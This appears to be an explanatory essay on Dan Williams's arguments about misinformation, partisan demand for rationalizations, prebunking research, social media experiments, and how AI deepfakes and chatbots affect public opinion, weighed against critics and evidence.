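# Dan Williams on misinformation, AI and public knowledge, and AI risk

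## Who Dan Williams is and how he thinks people come to believe things

Dan Williams is a philosopher at the University of Sussex who studies why people believe what they do, especially in politics. He argues that much of the alarm about misinformation (false or misleading content, intentional or not) rests on the mistaken idea that people absorb whatever they see. He has applied that argument to deepfakes, AI propaganda and chatbots, and he also discusses whether advanced AI could threaten human survival or become conscious.

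Williams took his MPhil (2015) and PhD (2018) at Cambridge, spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher in Antwerp, and returned to Cambridge for a research fellowship at Corpus Christi College. *Dan Williams*, a profile from the fellowship years on the site of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes his work on the idea that a lot of apparent irrationality is socially strategic, because people have social goals that conflict with getting at the truth. That idea still runs through his writing. He is now an associate fellow of the centre, and Public Seminar's *Dan Williams* page listed him as an associate professor at Sussex in October 2025. He writes the newsletter Conspicuous Cognition for a general audience. The political writer Yascha Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Misinformation*, introduced it as a mix of philosophy and scientific research on the forces that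 shape society and politics. Williams's *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast* covers the same subjects and spends a good deal of time on AI.

### A market for justifications

In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, published in the journal Economics and Philosophy, Williams (2022) argues that beliefs do more for people than guide their choices. Economists often treat a belief as a tool for making decisions. A forecast of rain, for example, helps you decide whether to take an umbrella, and a false forecast is no use to you. If beliefs had no other use, nobody would turn down free information. But some beliefs are comforting, and some spare the believer an unwelcome duty, as when an addict denies having a problem that would otherwise call for action. Others change how people treat the believer, and in politics this effect matters most. A belief that flatters one's own side helps win others over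 to that side, and a belief that only a committed member would hold shows loyalty.

Being wrong often does people little harm. One citizen's opinion about tariffs has almost no effect on tariffs, but it may lose that citizen some friends. Williams considers the possibility that people could keep accurate beliefs private and pretend to agree with their group. But pretending takes effort and they might be found out, so sincerely believing what the group believes is sometimes easier and safer.

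However, people can't acquire a belief just by wanting it. No sum of money would get anyone to believe, on the spot, that the moon is made of cheese. People can engage in motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a conclusion they want to reach, but it works only if they find reasons that seem to bear on whether the conclusion is true. Williams calls this the rationalization constraint. He draws it from experimental psychology. For example, people inflate their opinion of themselves much less on traits with objective criteria than on vague ones, and they seem to give up a favoured opinion once the evidence against it is strong enough. The reasons still don't have to be very good, because someone who has already settled on the conclusion needs to inspect them only superficially.

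Psychologists had mostly assumed that people justify the beliefs they want to hold on their own, by searching and remembering selectively and holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. Williams adds a division of labour. When many people want to hold the same belief, some of them can benefit from specialising in justifying it, much as a few people farm the food that everyone eats. He calls the result a rationalization market, where people compete to supply justifications for beliefs that an audience already wants to hold.

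Suppliers earn money from subscriptions and from selling their audience's attention to advertisers. They also earn prestige, which helps to explain why so many people write political threads and blog posts without being paid. Justifications are unusual products because any number of people can use the same one at once, and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay. Suppliers address this by building a reputation, so that their audience returns to them instead of looking for each argument separately. Demand also changes with events. When new evidence of a nation's past crimes emerges, patriots become keener to hear a rebuttal, and both existing and new suppliers start producing one.

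None of this requires anyone to lie. A claim the audience recognises as false cannot justify anything, and well-chosen facts can justify a belief better than falsehoods. Williams compares the suppliers to defence lawyers, who differ in skill and select what helps the client.

His main illustration is American cable news. In the middle of the twentieth century, a fairly unpolarized public got its news from a handful of channels, which presented politics in a neutral, point-counterpoint format. Then the parties sorted into more distinct camps, cable gave viewers more channels, and in 1987 the federal government dropped the Fairness Doctrine, which had restrained the most partisan broadcasting. Committed partisans now wanted material that existing channels did not offer. Fox News set out to serve conservatives in the 1990s, and its regular audience grew by roughly half between 2000 and 2004,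 while the audiences of other cable news providers did not grow. MSNBC dropped its centrist approach in 2006 and began to do the same for liberal Democrats. Both channels sell viewers reasons to think the other party is dangerous, but neither could advertise this, because viewers want to feel objective. Some suppliers also discourage their audiences from trusting sources that might correct them. The radio host Rush Limbaugh told listeners that government, academia, science and the media were the "Four Corners of Deceit", which gave them a reason to dismiss anyone who contradicted him.

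This demand-side explanation traces false belief more to what audiences want than to what they happen to see. Williams grants that causation runs in both directions, with Fox catering to partisan viewers and also making them more partisan. He also grants that inflaming partisans can itself be a business strategy. But he cites research by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that the slant of American newspapers followed the politics of their readers rather than their owners. Once they allowed for geography and audience, two papers with the same owner were no more alike in slant than two papers picked at random.

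A second worry is that people may just trust sources that have agreed with them before, which could be reasonable. Williams replies that partisans will give up money to avoid hearing the other side, which someone seeking the truth would not do. He also points out that Republican voters largely accepted their party's reversal on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump. He infers that they wanted to protect the belief that their side deserved to win, and were not strongly attached to the policies.

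I̶t seems right that this second example supports the theory, but it also gives a lot away.

If voters take their position on tariffs from their party, party leaders and friendly media have wide freedom over policy, even if they cannot change which side anyone is on. Williams presents the whole paper as speculative, and it contains no formal model of the market.

### Too gullible or too stubborn

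The theory works only if audiences are choosy about what they believe. If people believed whatever they were told, suppliers could create any belief they liked and wouldn't need to cater to what people already want. Williams draws here on Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Mercier argues that humans gain enormously from communication, but speakers often have reason to mislead, so listeners must have evolved ways to protect themselves. They check whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the argument for it is good, and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. In *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, published in Reason, he concludes that people are, if anything, too hard to influence.

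Williams said much the same about advice in Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us?* (2022): people rely too much on their own intuitions and too little on what others tell them, though he gave no figure for this. On mass persuasion, his 2025 essay *Scapegoating the Algorithm* describes a trial that sampled 39,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Researchers removed political advertisements from the feeds of some of these users for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

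In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, Mercier also argues that nearly everyone has come across correct information about COVID vaccines and the 2020 election. He concludes that those who still hold false beliefs on these subjects must be accepting too little of what they are told. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because a person who rejects the correct information may distrust experts, or may have believed a falsehood too easily at the start and defended it ever since.

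Williams qualifies Mercier's work in a way that connects it to his own. He told Nautilus that people are vigilant when they want to be accurate, but less vigilant about claims that support what they want to believe. He called this "almost a strategic gullibility".

A plausibility check compares new claims with old beliefs, but the old beliefs had to come from somewhere. If mere exposure helped to form them, then the media supply shapes the beliefs people later use to judge it. The philosophers Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, make a version of this objection to both Mercier and Williams. They hold that people automatically accept a claim as they understand it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort and often fails to happen. Their main evidence is the illusory truth effect, studied by psychologists for about 45 years, in which people rate a statement as truer when they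 have met it before. Repetition raises ratings even for "The Earth is a perfect square". In one experiment, seeing a fake news story once before roughly doubled the rate at which people called it true, even though it had been flagged as false. In another, people read a crime report while distracted, and details that the experimenters had labelled false affected the prison sentence they recommended.

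Two of their complaints about Williams seem unfair. They write that he assumes the rationalization constraint without argument, but he lists several lines of experimental evidence for it in a long footnote. They write that on his view nobody could signal a belief while privately rejecting it, but he discusses that case. The evidence on repetition is harder for him to answer. Hardly anyone wants the Earth to be square, so demand cannot explain why hearing the claim that it is square twice makes the claim more believable.

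Williams has conceded part of the point. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, he granted that checking claims against existing beliefs goes wrong when those beliefs are mistaken, "as they often are", and that even a perfectly rational person can end up in error after seeing selective evidence or trusting the wrong people. So he accepts that exposure matters, but denies that it usually works by bypassing judgement. The social scientist Sacha Altay, whom Williams quotes, replies differently that people do not fall into rabbit holes but "jump in and dig". Reviews of online behaviour partly support Altay, since they find that a narrow and already motivated fringe sees most of the false and inflammatory content. They do not explain how those people came to want it.

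A higher truth rating in a laboratory is a much smaller effect than a changed vote, and the advertising trial suggests that political loyalties hardly change over a few weeks. But years of earlier supply probably created some of what Williams calls demand, and no six-week trial could detect that.

### What social media revealed

Williams applied the theory to social media in a second essay, *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (Public Seminar, 2025). He thinks the main effect of social media was to let people air views that mostly existed already. For most of history, a small elite controlled who could address the public, and editors kept out many popular views, often for good reason. Platforms removed the editors. The usual account, which he thinks gets the main effect wrong, is that algorithms rewarding attention spread sensational and divisive material, which misleads people into supporting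 populists. He thinks chatbots have the opposite effect to social media and pull opinion towards the experts.

He has some evidence for this. The political scientist Joe Uscinski and colleagues ran four analyses of whether belief in conspiracy theories had grown over time, and found no systematic sign that it had. Laurenz Guenther has found that European members of parliament are far more liberal than their voters on immigration, crime and similar subjects. The gap between the average voter and the average member is as wide as the one between conservative and socialist members. A medium that gives people what they want would probably favour views on the voters' side of that gap, including right-wing populism.

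Williams does not celebrate the result. He describes the movement around Trump as authoritarian and corrupt, and suggests that social media may endanger democracy by providing too much democracy. He also accepts that algorithms make popular content worse.

If social media feeds manufactured people's opinions, changing the feeds should change those opinions. Academic researchers led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test this around the 2020 election. Williams reports that one team reduced the posts Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, another switched users of both platforms from the algorithm's ranking to a feed with the newest posts first, and a third removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms, and those without reshares saw far less political news, including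 news from untrustworthy sources. But none of the teams detected a meaningful change in political attitudes or polarization. In a further experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. The effects on polarization, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy were close to zero.

These large randomized trials are evidence against the idea that a feed can quickly transform a person's politics. Williams acknowledges that they covered two platforms for at most about three months, after Meta had already tightened its moderation, and that some social scientists dispute the methods.

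He supports them with comparisons over time and between countries. Between 1996 and 2016, polarization in the United States rose most among older people, who used social media least. Over four decades, hostility between supporters of rival parties fell in half of the twelve rich countries that the economist Levi Boxell and colleagues compared, although social media spread in all of them. This shows that social media does not polarize a country by itself, though it could do so in combination with something else, such as America's rigid two-party system.

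There is also evidence on the other side. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) lists consistent correlations between social media use and both polarization and trust in political institutions. Porot and Mandelbaum cite a survey of four countries in the Sahel, where WhatsApp users were more hostile to France than non-users, and frequent users more hostile than occasional ones. Williams usually answers correlations by saying that people choose media that suit their existing views. That answer applies to both of these findings, but not to experiments. When researchers had people leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, polarization fell slightly.

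A more recent experiment challenges Williams's account more directly. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a commentary by Tucker, who co-led the 2020 project, and Jenny Allen on a new study in *Science*. The researchers reranked posts expressing partisan animosity in people's feeds, without needing a platform's cooperation, and this changed how people felt about the opposing party. The finding is compatible with the 2020 results, since a newest-first feed can still be full of hostile posts. But it means that what a feed shows people can affect how much they dislike each other, which Williams tends to play down.

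His own explanation also implies an effect that none of these experiments could detect. He argues in the Public Seminar essay that platforms normalized certain excluded views by showing audiences and ambitious politicians how popular those views were. This change would affect even people who have never opened Facebook, so comparing users with one another would not reveal it. In the earlier essay, Williams notes that nobody can remove the platforms from a whole society to test their effect, and he claims only moderately strong confidence that social media is not the main cause of America's troubles with truth and trust. Even that may be a little too confident, given how much political influence he attributed to social media a few months later.

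## Whether misinformation is a major cause of political problems

Many researchers believe that misinformation does far more political damage than Williams thinks. One of the most prominent is Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge whose book *Foolproof* compares misinformation to a virus that people catch. He argues that it endangers public health, elections and democracy. He also thinks that correcting people who already believe a falsehood works less well than preparing them to resist it beforehand, which he compares to vaccination.

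In his Boston Review piece on the book, Williams traces this idea to the 1950s. Some American prisoners of war chose to go to China after the Korean War, and many people at home concluded that their captors had brainwashed them. The social psychologist William McGuire proposed protecting the public by exposing people to a weak dose of propaganda and warning them about the techniques behind it. Van der Linden revived this method, known as inoculation or prebunking. He first used it against particular claims about climate change, then looked for techniques common to all misinformation so that a single inoculation would work against many falsehoods. He settled on six: discrediting critics, playing on emotion, polarizing people, impersonating others, alleging conspiracies and trolling. In his online game Bad News, players pose as fake-news tycoons and earn a badge for each technique they master.

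A group of misinformation researchers argued in a 2024 commentary in *Nature* that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people might think. They cited a July 2023 survey in which almost 40% of Americans, and almost 70% of Republicans, denied that the 2020 presidential election was legitimate. They accepted that nobody can sort every claim into true or false, but said that many are easy to sort, including the claim that fraud decided that election. They also said that calls to wait for better evidence before acting resemble the tactics that tobacco and oil companies used to delay regulation.

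### What counts as misinformation

Williams thinks this debate depends on the word "misinformation", which people use in two ways. He presented this as a dilemma in the conversation with Mounk. Defined narrowly, misinformation means clear falsehoods and fabrications, such as the invented story that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. This kind can do harm, and in the Hear This Idea interview Williams said that fabricated news had played a role in that year's racist riots in the UK. But it is rare, making up about 1 to 5% of the news people encounter by Altay's estimate, and it mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

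A broad definition of misinformation also includes true statements that mislead because of what they emphasise or leave out. Williams agrees that this kind is common and influential, but it includes much of what respectable journalists and academics produce. Newspapers report unusual events, so even a fair-minded one gives a skewed picture of the world. He says researchers who study climate misinformation look almost entirely at denial and seldom at exaggeration, such as the claim that climate change will probably end humanity. People's values and prior beliefs also affect whether they think a true report lacks important context. A fact-checker can check whether the Pope endorsed Trump, but has no neutral way to decide whether a newspaper pays too much attention to crimes by immigrants.

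He applies the dilemma to a World Economic Forum survey in which experts ranked misinformation as the greatest global risk of the next two years, above nuclear war and economic collapse. He thinks the ranking is absurd if misinformation is defined narrowly, and means very little if it is defined broadly, because almost any bad decision involves some misleading information.

Williams objects to scientists who present findings about misinformation as objective and to officials who make rules against it, but he doesn't mind if ordinary citizens use the word loosely. He also denies that all sides are equally bad. He told Mounk that the failings of elite institutions "pale in comparison" to those of the populist right in the United States.

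Van der Linden does not always define misinformation narrowly. Williams says that *Foolproof* mostly treats it as straightforwardly false information, but in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) van der Linden defined it as information that is false or misleading. Either definition is reasonable, but researchers risk counting the harm done by all false or misleading information and then testing their remedies on the straightforwardly false kind.

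The US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) quotes Williams's claim that "there can't be a science of misleading content" among challenges to the field. The report accepts that misinformation is difficult to define and measure, but rejects criticism of the field's origins because research on the subject began well before Brexit and Trump. This response doesn't really answer the dilemma. The committee's early working definition of misinformation was information that counters the scientific consensus, but its chair, Kasisomayajula Viswanath, acknowledged in an article on the Pulitzer Center site that the consensus can turn out to be wrong. *Misinformed about misinformation* more practically suggests that researchers specify the kind of content they studied and explain why they consider it misleading.

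A better reply to Williams is that some misleading content is easy to identify even on the broad definition. Internal documents prove that tobacco companies knew in the 1950s and 1960s that smoking was linked to lung cancer, yet the companies kept disputing the link in public. Recognizing that campaign as deceptive doesn't require a neutral judge of political values, so Williams overstates how subjective the broad category is. Still, historians had access to internal documents of a kind that a fact-checker working to a deadline will almost never have.

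### Accurate stories that mislead

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured the effect of both kinds of content in a 2024 study in *Science*. They first ran survey experiments with more than 18,000 people to see how vaccine headlines changed willingness to get vaccinated against COVID. They used the results to predict the effect of about 13,000 links that circulated on Facebook early in the vaccine rollout, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

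Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false made up about 0.3% of the views. A flagged link did more damage per view than other vaccine content, but few people saw one. Far more people saw stories in reputable outlets about rare deaths after vaccination, including a widely shared one in the Chicago Tribune. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Allen and Rand report that this misleading coverage increased vaccine hesitancy nearly 50 times as much as the flagged links did.

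This supports Williams on two points, since outright fabrication was rare and mainstream journalism had a much larger effect. He had used accurate reports of vaccine deaths as his standard example of true but misleading content. He had already argued in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* (2022) that attention to misinformation distracts from more important ways of misleading people.

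But the study also found that headlines changed what people said they would do, which doesn't fit easily with Williams's emphasis on how stubborn audiences are. Allen and Rand also suggest a way to make the broad definition less subjective. Researchers could show a story to people at random and measure whether their beliefs become less accurate, instead of asking a panel whether the story is misleading.

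I̶t is a good suggestion, though it only works where researchers know which beliefs are accurate.

The *Science* study did not quite do this either, because it measured willingness to be vaccinated, which even a fair report of a real side effect might lower. Its figures are also predictions about intentions, so they don't show how many people went unvaccinated because of what they read. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with any view that misleading content barely matters.

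### Whether inoculation works

Williams's main objection to inoculation is that misinformation has no distinguishing marks. A claim's truth depends on the world, so nobody can judge it from the wording alone. He finds that most of the techniques van der Linden lists also appear in reliable content. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech plays on emotion. Feminists and anti-racists have polarized people. Senior figures in the Catholic Church really did conspire to cover up child abuse, and *Foolproof* itself tries to discredit people. Calm language can also deceive, as when officials call torture "enhanced interrogation". Van der Linden's list omits cherry-picking, which Williams considers one of the most effective techniques. Readers can't easily detect it because they never see what the writer left out.

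Defenders of inoculation can reply that a cue doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Carrasco-Farré found that misinformation was ten times more likely than reliable news to rely on negative emotional appeals. Lebernegg and colleagues combined many such cues, and their best models classified content correctly more than 83% of the time. Williams accepts that fake-news sites use more emotional language than the New York Times, but he says this finding is about one rare kind of misinformation.

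Because false news is rare, even a reader or program that is usually right can reject more true items than false ones. Suppose that 3% of news items are false, in the middle of Altay's range, and that the reader judges 83% of both true and false items correctly. Out of 1,000 items, 30 are false, and the reader catches about 25 of them but also rejects about 165 of the 970 true ones. Only around 13% of the rejected items are false. That share would be higher for someone who spends all day on conspiracy sites, which most people don't do.

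The trials therefore need to show that people become better at telling true from false, and not just more suspicious. In a typical experiment with Bad News, people rated the reliability of the same headlines before and after playing, and rated the misleading ones lower afterwards. Williams explains why this isn't enough. Someone who sees five true and five false headlines might call all ten true before the game and all ten false after it. Their score on the false headlines would rise from 0 to 100%, but they would be no better at telling the two kinds apart.

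The psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments on inoculation games with a method that separates these two effects. They found that the games mostly made players more willing to call any headline false. Van der Linden and his collaborator Jon Roozenbeek had tried to rule this out by including two accurate headlines in one experiment, and players did not become more doubtful of those. But the headlines said that Trump wanted a border wall and that Brexit would happen that year. Williams points out that everyone already knew both, so even a very suspicious player would have accepted them.

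The researchers also wrote the misleading examples themselves, to illustrate the techniques the game taught. One read "New study shows that left-wing people lie far more than right-wing people". Van der Linden said they did this because participants might have recognised fake news that had actually circulated. Williams asks why the same worry did not apply to the accurate headlines.

In a later trial, published in 2022, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested short videos instead of games. They showed videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube and, within about a day, asked some viewers and a control group to identify the technique in a sample headline. Across roughly 22,000 people, the videos raised the share of correct answers by about 5 percentage points. Lewandowsky, in *Disinformation campaigns are undermining democracy. Here's how we can fight back*,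 describes a larger campaign that showed videos to 38 million people in Eastern Europe and "frequently improved" their ability to recognise misleading rhetoric about Ukrainian refugees. Both results concern recognition of a technique and don't establish that viewers' beliefs became more accurate.

In 2025, Almog Simchon, van der Linden and colleagues pooled 33 inoculation experiments and analysed them with the same kind of method the critics had used. They found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them more suspicious in general. This is the most direct answer to the charge of mere suspicion, and it weakens the strongest empirical claim in Williams's review, which appeared before the new analysis. His objection about the test material still stands, because a study can only measure discernment on the items its designers chose. Inoculation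 probably helps people a little with crude manipulation, but there is much less reason to expect it to help with a true story about a rare vaccine death.

### Symptom or cause

Even if everyone agreed on how to define misinformation and how much of it people see, it could still be more a result of political problems than a cause of them. In an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Williams argues that the disease metaphor often reverses cause and effect. Distrust of institutions and hatred of the other party create the demand that a rationalization market meets. He attributes the distrust partly to paranoid personalities, but also to real failures by institutions, such as telling "noble lies" to manage the public's behaviour. Some people also feel shut out of power, often with good reason.

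In *On Highbrow Misinformation*, Williams adds that blaming misinformation for support for populists is convenient for the establishment (governments, mainstream media, scientific bodies and other official institutions). If voters support populists because someone fooled them, the establishment isn't to blame, and nobody needs to take voters' wishes on immigration or crime seriously. This may explain why the explanation is popular, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is wrong. Critics could just as easily say that Williams's account is convenient for people who spread falsehoods.

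Van der Linden and his allies have answered this criticism several times. Van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2024), in *Misinformation is a threat to society*, argue that misinformation has clear and measurable effects, and that playing them down endangers fact-based public debate. Ecker, Tay and colleagues, in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reject the arguments that misinformation is too rare to matter much and that it lacks causal influence. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, call it a false dichotomy to treat misinformation as either a symptom or a cause. That seems logically right, since a symptom of one problem can cause others.

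The critics have narrowed their claim in response. *Misinformation is a symptom*, a commentary on Ecker and colleagues' paper, grants that misinformation shapes the form a false belief takes, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but denies that this makes misinformation the cause of vaccine refusal. Someone who distrusts doctors might refuse anyway and pick up the autism story as a reason. Adams et al. (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, reviewed research from many disciplines and likewise concluded that nobody had established a causal link from such beliefs to harmful behaviour.

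The 2020 election is probably the hardest case for Williams. Arceneaux and Truex found that the share of Republicans who considered the result legitimate fell from nearly 75% on election day to about 40% a few days later, as Trump stepped up his false claims of fraud. General distrust of institutions surely did not grow that much in a few days. Williams could reply that defeat created a sudden demand for excuses, which his theory allows for. But Republicans would have had much less to base those excuses on if Trump had conceded. Trump's claims seem to have mattered, even though they worked only because his supporters already trusted him.

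It doesn't follow that the virus model is right. The falsehood came from a sitting president and reached people through television as well as social media. As Allen and Rand note, removing every fake-news link from Facebook would not have stopped Trump from lying in televised debates. Williams has a strong case that obscure websites did not create the movement around Trump, but a weaker one if he means that falsehoods in general only reflect what people already wanted.

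A rumour can lead to violence by convincing only a few people, far fewer than it would usually need to convince to change an election result. In India in 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp groups and incited at least 16 mob lynchings, in which 29 people died. Distrust of the police may have made the rumours more dangerous, but it's hard to believe that the same people would have died without them. Williams's evidence that misinformation is rare comes mostly from well-studied Western countries, as he acknowledges, so it tells us little about places where people get much of their news from private messaging groups.

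### What to do about it

Williams argues in the Institute of Art and Ideas essay that when distrust is the underlying problem, debunking, prebunking and censorship are unlikely to work very well and may make matters worse. People who distrust fact-checkers will not defer to them. They also quickly notice when an institution polices its opponents' errors but overlooks its own, and he thinks this hypocrisy drives away the people the institution most needs to reach.

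Williams still thinks persuasion can have some effect. In the Hear This Idea interview, he cited experiments in which people who read a good argument moved a little towards its conclusion, although the effect faded over time. He also thinks there should be a norm against deliberately spreading falsehoods. But he would rather people enforced it mostly through reputation and criticism, because they disagree so strongly about what is false that any official enforcer will look partisan.

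Williams mainly recommends making institutions more trustworthy. He told Mounk that experts and journalists often face worse consequences for pointing out misinformation on their own side than for spreading it, and he wants to reverse that. He told Nautilus that belonging to communities that cut across political lines would weaken people's motive to defend their group at the expense of the truth, though he wasn't sure how many people would try it.

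Improving institutions is sensible but slow, and Williams's own theory raises a problem for it. If people earn money and status by giving audiences reasons to distrust the establishment, they will keep doing so after the establishment improves, because even an honest health agency will make mistakes they can use. Better institutions would probably win back some of the doubters, but Williams doesn't estimate how many.

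Williams's opponents mostly don't ask for censorship. The *Nature* commentary recommends correcting false claims, reminding users to think about accuracy, and briefly delaying people who try to share an article they haven't opened. It also cites evidence that correcting claims of election fraud raised trust in American elections. These measures are modest, and Williams's objections to official arbiters of truth apply to only some of them.

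In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, a change that serves as a rough test of doing less about misinformation. Under the programme, outside organisations rated posts and Facebook reduced the spread of those they rated false. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with a version of Community Notes, the system on X in which users write short corrections. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

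The new system partly avoids the problem of finding a neutral judge, because no single organisation decides. It can also cover more content. A few months before Meta's announcement, Allen and Rand had complained that platforms often exempted politicians from fact-checking and gave low priority to checking mainstream outlets, where they had found most of the harm. They recommended community notes for misleading posts that break no rule. M. R. Allen and colleagues found that community fact-checks of COVID content were 97% accurate. But contributors choose which posts to check, and Jennifer Allen and colleagues found in 2022 that partisanship affected those choices on X.

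Ending professional fact-checking was still a strange way to act on these findings, since Meta could have added notes and kept the fact-checkers. It gave up expert checking of plain fabrications, which are the easiest claims to judge and the ones where Williams's worries about bias apply least. The harm may be hard to detect in national surveys. If fabricated stories doubled from 3% to 6% of the news on Facebook, the other 94% would still not be fabricated, and the minority who already seek out such stories would probably see most of the increase.

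## What AI will do to public knowledge and persuasion

Many people who worried about misinformation worried more once AI could produce it cheaply. They feared that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) would trick voters or make them distrust real recordings. They also feared that propagandists would use AI to write unusually persuasive arguments, run campaigns without human staff, and tailor each message to its reader. According to the World Economic Forum, AI was a large part of why experts put misinformation at the top of its short-term risk ranking in 2024. That January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

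### Williams's case against the alarm

In February 2024 Williams published an essay arguing that commentators greatly overstated the threat of AI-based disinformation to Western democracies. He began from his general view that disinformation is not at the root of modern political problems. He acknowledged that people could be wrong about the threat from earlier disinformation and right about the threat from AI, but he thought most of the reasons for doubting the first also applied to the second.

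His second claim was that persuasion is extremely hard, for much the same reasons that Mercier gives. Outside experiments, people also choose what to read. If a friend's post convinces someone that the Pope has endorsed Trump, the belief won't last once the BBC doesn't report the endorsement, and the friend will lose credibility too. Votes are even harder to change. Williams asked an acquaintance who feared AI's effect on elections whether she expected disinformation to trick her into voting Conservative, and she conceded that she didn't. Her answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone expects to be fooled.

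Williams also argued that propagandists would struggle to find an audience. The median YouTube video has forty views and no likes or comments. Anyone spreading AI disinformation has to compete for attention with established outlets, which gain by exposing a rival's fabrications. The minority of people who distrust those outlets would ignore the exposure, but they already have plenty of content that suits them.

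Finally, he expected the establishment to have more powerful AI than its opponents. GPT-4, for example, would readily argue for vaccines, but it was very hard to get it to argue against them. This led him to a different worry, taken from the blogger Scott Alexander, that AI might help the establishment entrench its narratives and drown out dissent.

Readers of the essay objected on an online forum. One expected the establishment's AI to be only slightly better, and doubted that good propaganda cancels out bad when people mostly see what suits their views. Williams replied that he didn't think a victory for establishment propaganda would be good, and was only denying that AI would help just one side. The same reader said people who see a story on Facebook haven't chosen it for its source's reputation, and Williams answered that people overestimate how much others learn about politics there.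 Another reader suggested disinformation might be worth fighting even if it makes politics only slightly worse, because ignorance and apathy are much harder to fix.

The most serious criticism was that Williams gave plausible arguments with almost no numbers, so nobody could tell how much each one should reduce the worry. He called this a fair point about something he had written as a hobby, but complained that the alarmists weren't held to the same standard. He was probably right about that, but his forecast still needed numbers, and the experiments that later provided them did not all support it.

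### Deepfakes and the liar's dividend

The 2024 elections went roughly as Williams expected. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results. More false content has little effect unless more people want it, and better fakes add little when an old photograph with a false caption works just as well. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have more influence than a polished one from a stranger, because people trust the BBC to check it. Campaigns also often lack the detailed personal data needed to tailor messages.

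This agreement is only partly independent, since Williams had relied on earlier work by the same two researchers and Mercier. Nobody can rerun an election without deepfakes, so a small effect could also have gone unnoticed. But Biden won the New Hampshire primary easily despite the fake call, and later forecasts are similar. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them.

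Deepfakes can do harm without fooling anyone. Once people know that recordings are easy to fake, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally near Detroit. Thousands of people had been there, so the claim was easy to refute.

News organisations can usually vouch for a real recording, but only to people who trust them. Williams's theory suggests that everyone else will welcome a reason to ignore an embarrassing video. Someone who lies that a real video is fake doesn't need to build an audience or change anyone's loyalties, so the obstacles Williams described in 2024 offer less protection against this lie than against propaganda.

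Exaggerated warnings about AI may reduce trust. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that trust could fall if people think politicians are using AI to meddle with elections, even where this is barely happening.

### Why Williams thinks chatbots favour experts

Two years later, Williams turned from propagandists to the chatbots people choose to consult. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to his essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", published on 3 March 2026. He uses the word to mean that chatbots move public opinion towards expert views, whereas social media moved influence away from experts.

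Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's distinction between media that give people a more shared picture of reality and media that make their pictures diverge. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews gives the printing press as an example of the second kind, because it let readers compare texts and notice contradictions. American network television made people's pictures more alike. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts.

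Matthews thinks chatbots resemble network television, because they give most users much the same answer to the same question. After an immigration agent shot Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, which annoyed many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews reports that rival chatbots gave similar answers.

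Williams explains this convergence mainly by what AI companies sell. In passages quoted in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), he argues that a company hoping to profit from expert-level intelligence has little reason to build a partisan or unreliable product. False answers could also damage its reputation or get it sued.

He thinks chatbots also have advantages over human experts. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he stresses that they can answer each person's own question and take any number of follow-ups without getting tired or frustrated. They are also polite, while experts who try to educate the public often come across as condescending, so accepting a correction from them can feel like a loss of status. A person who suspects that vaccines cause autism can raise one doubt after another with a chatbot without that embarrassment.

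Williams compares AI chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too large for anyone to understand at first hand, and wanted experts in these bureaus to gather facts and explain them to citizens and officials. Hvylya reports that Williams thinks the growth of civil services, science agencies and professional journalism after the Second World War partly achieved this, and that commercial chatbots are now achieving it in a form Lippmann could never have imagined. He rejects Lippmann's faith in experts, who he says are often biased and wrong.

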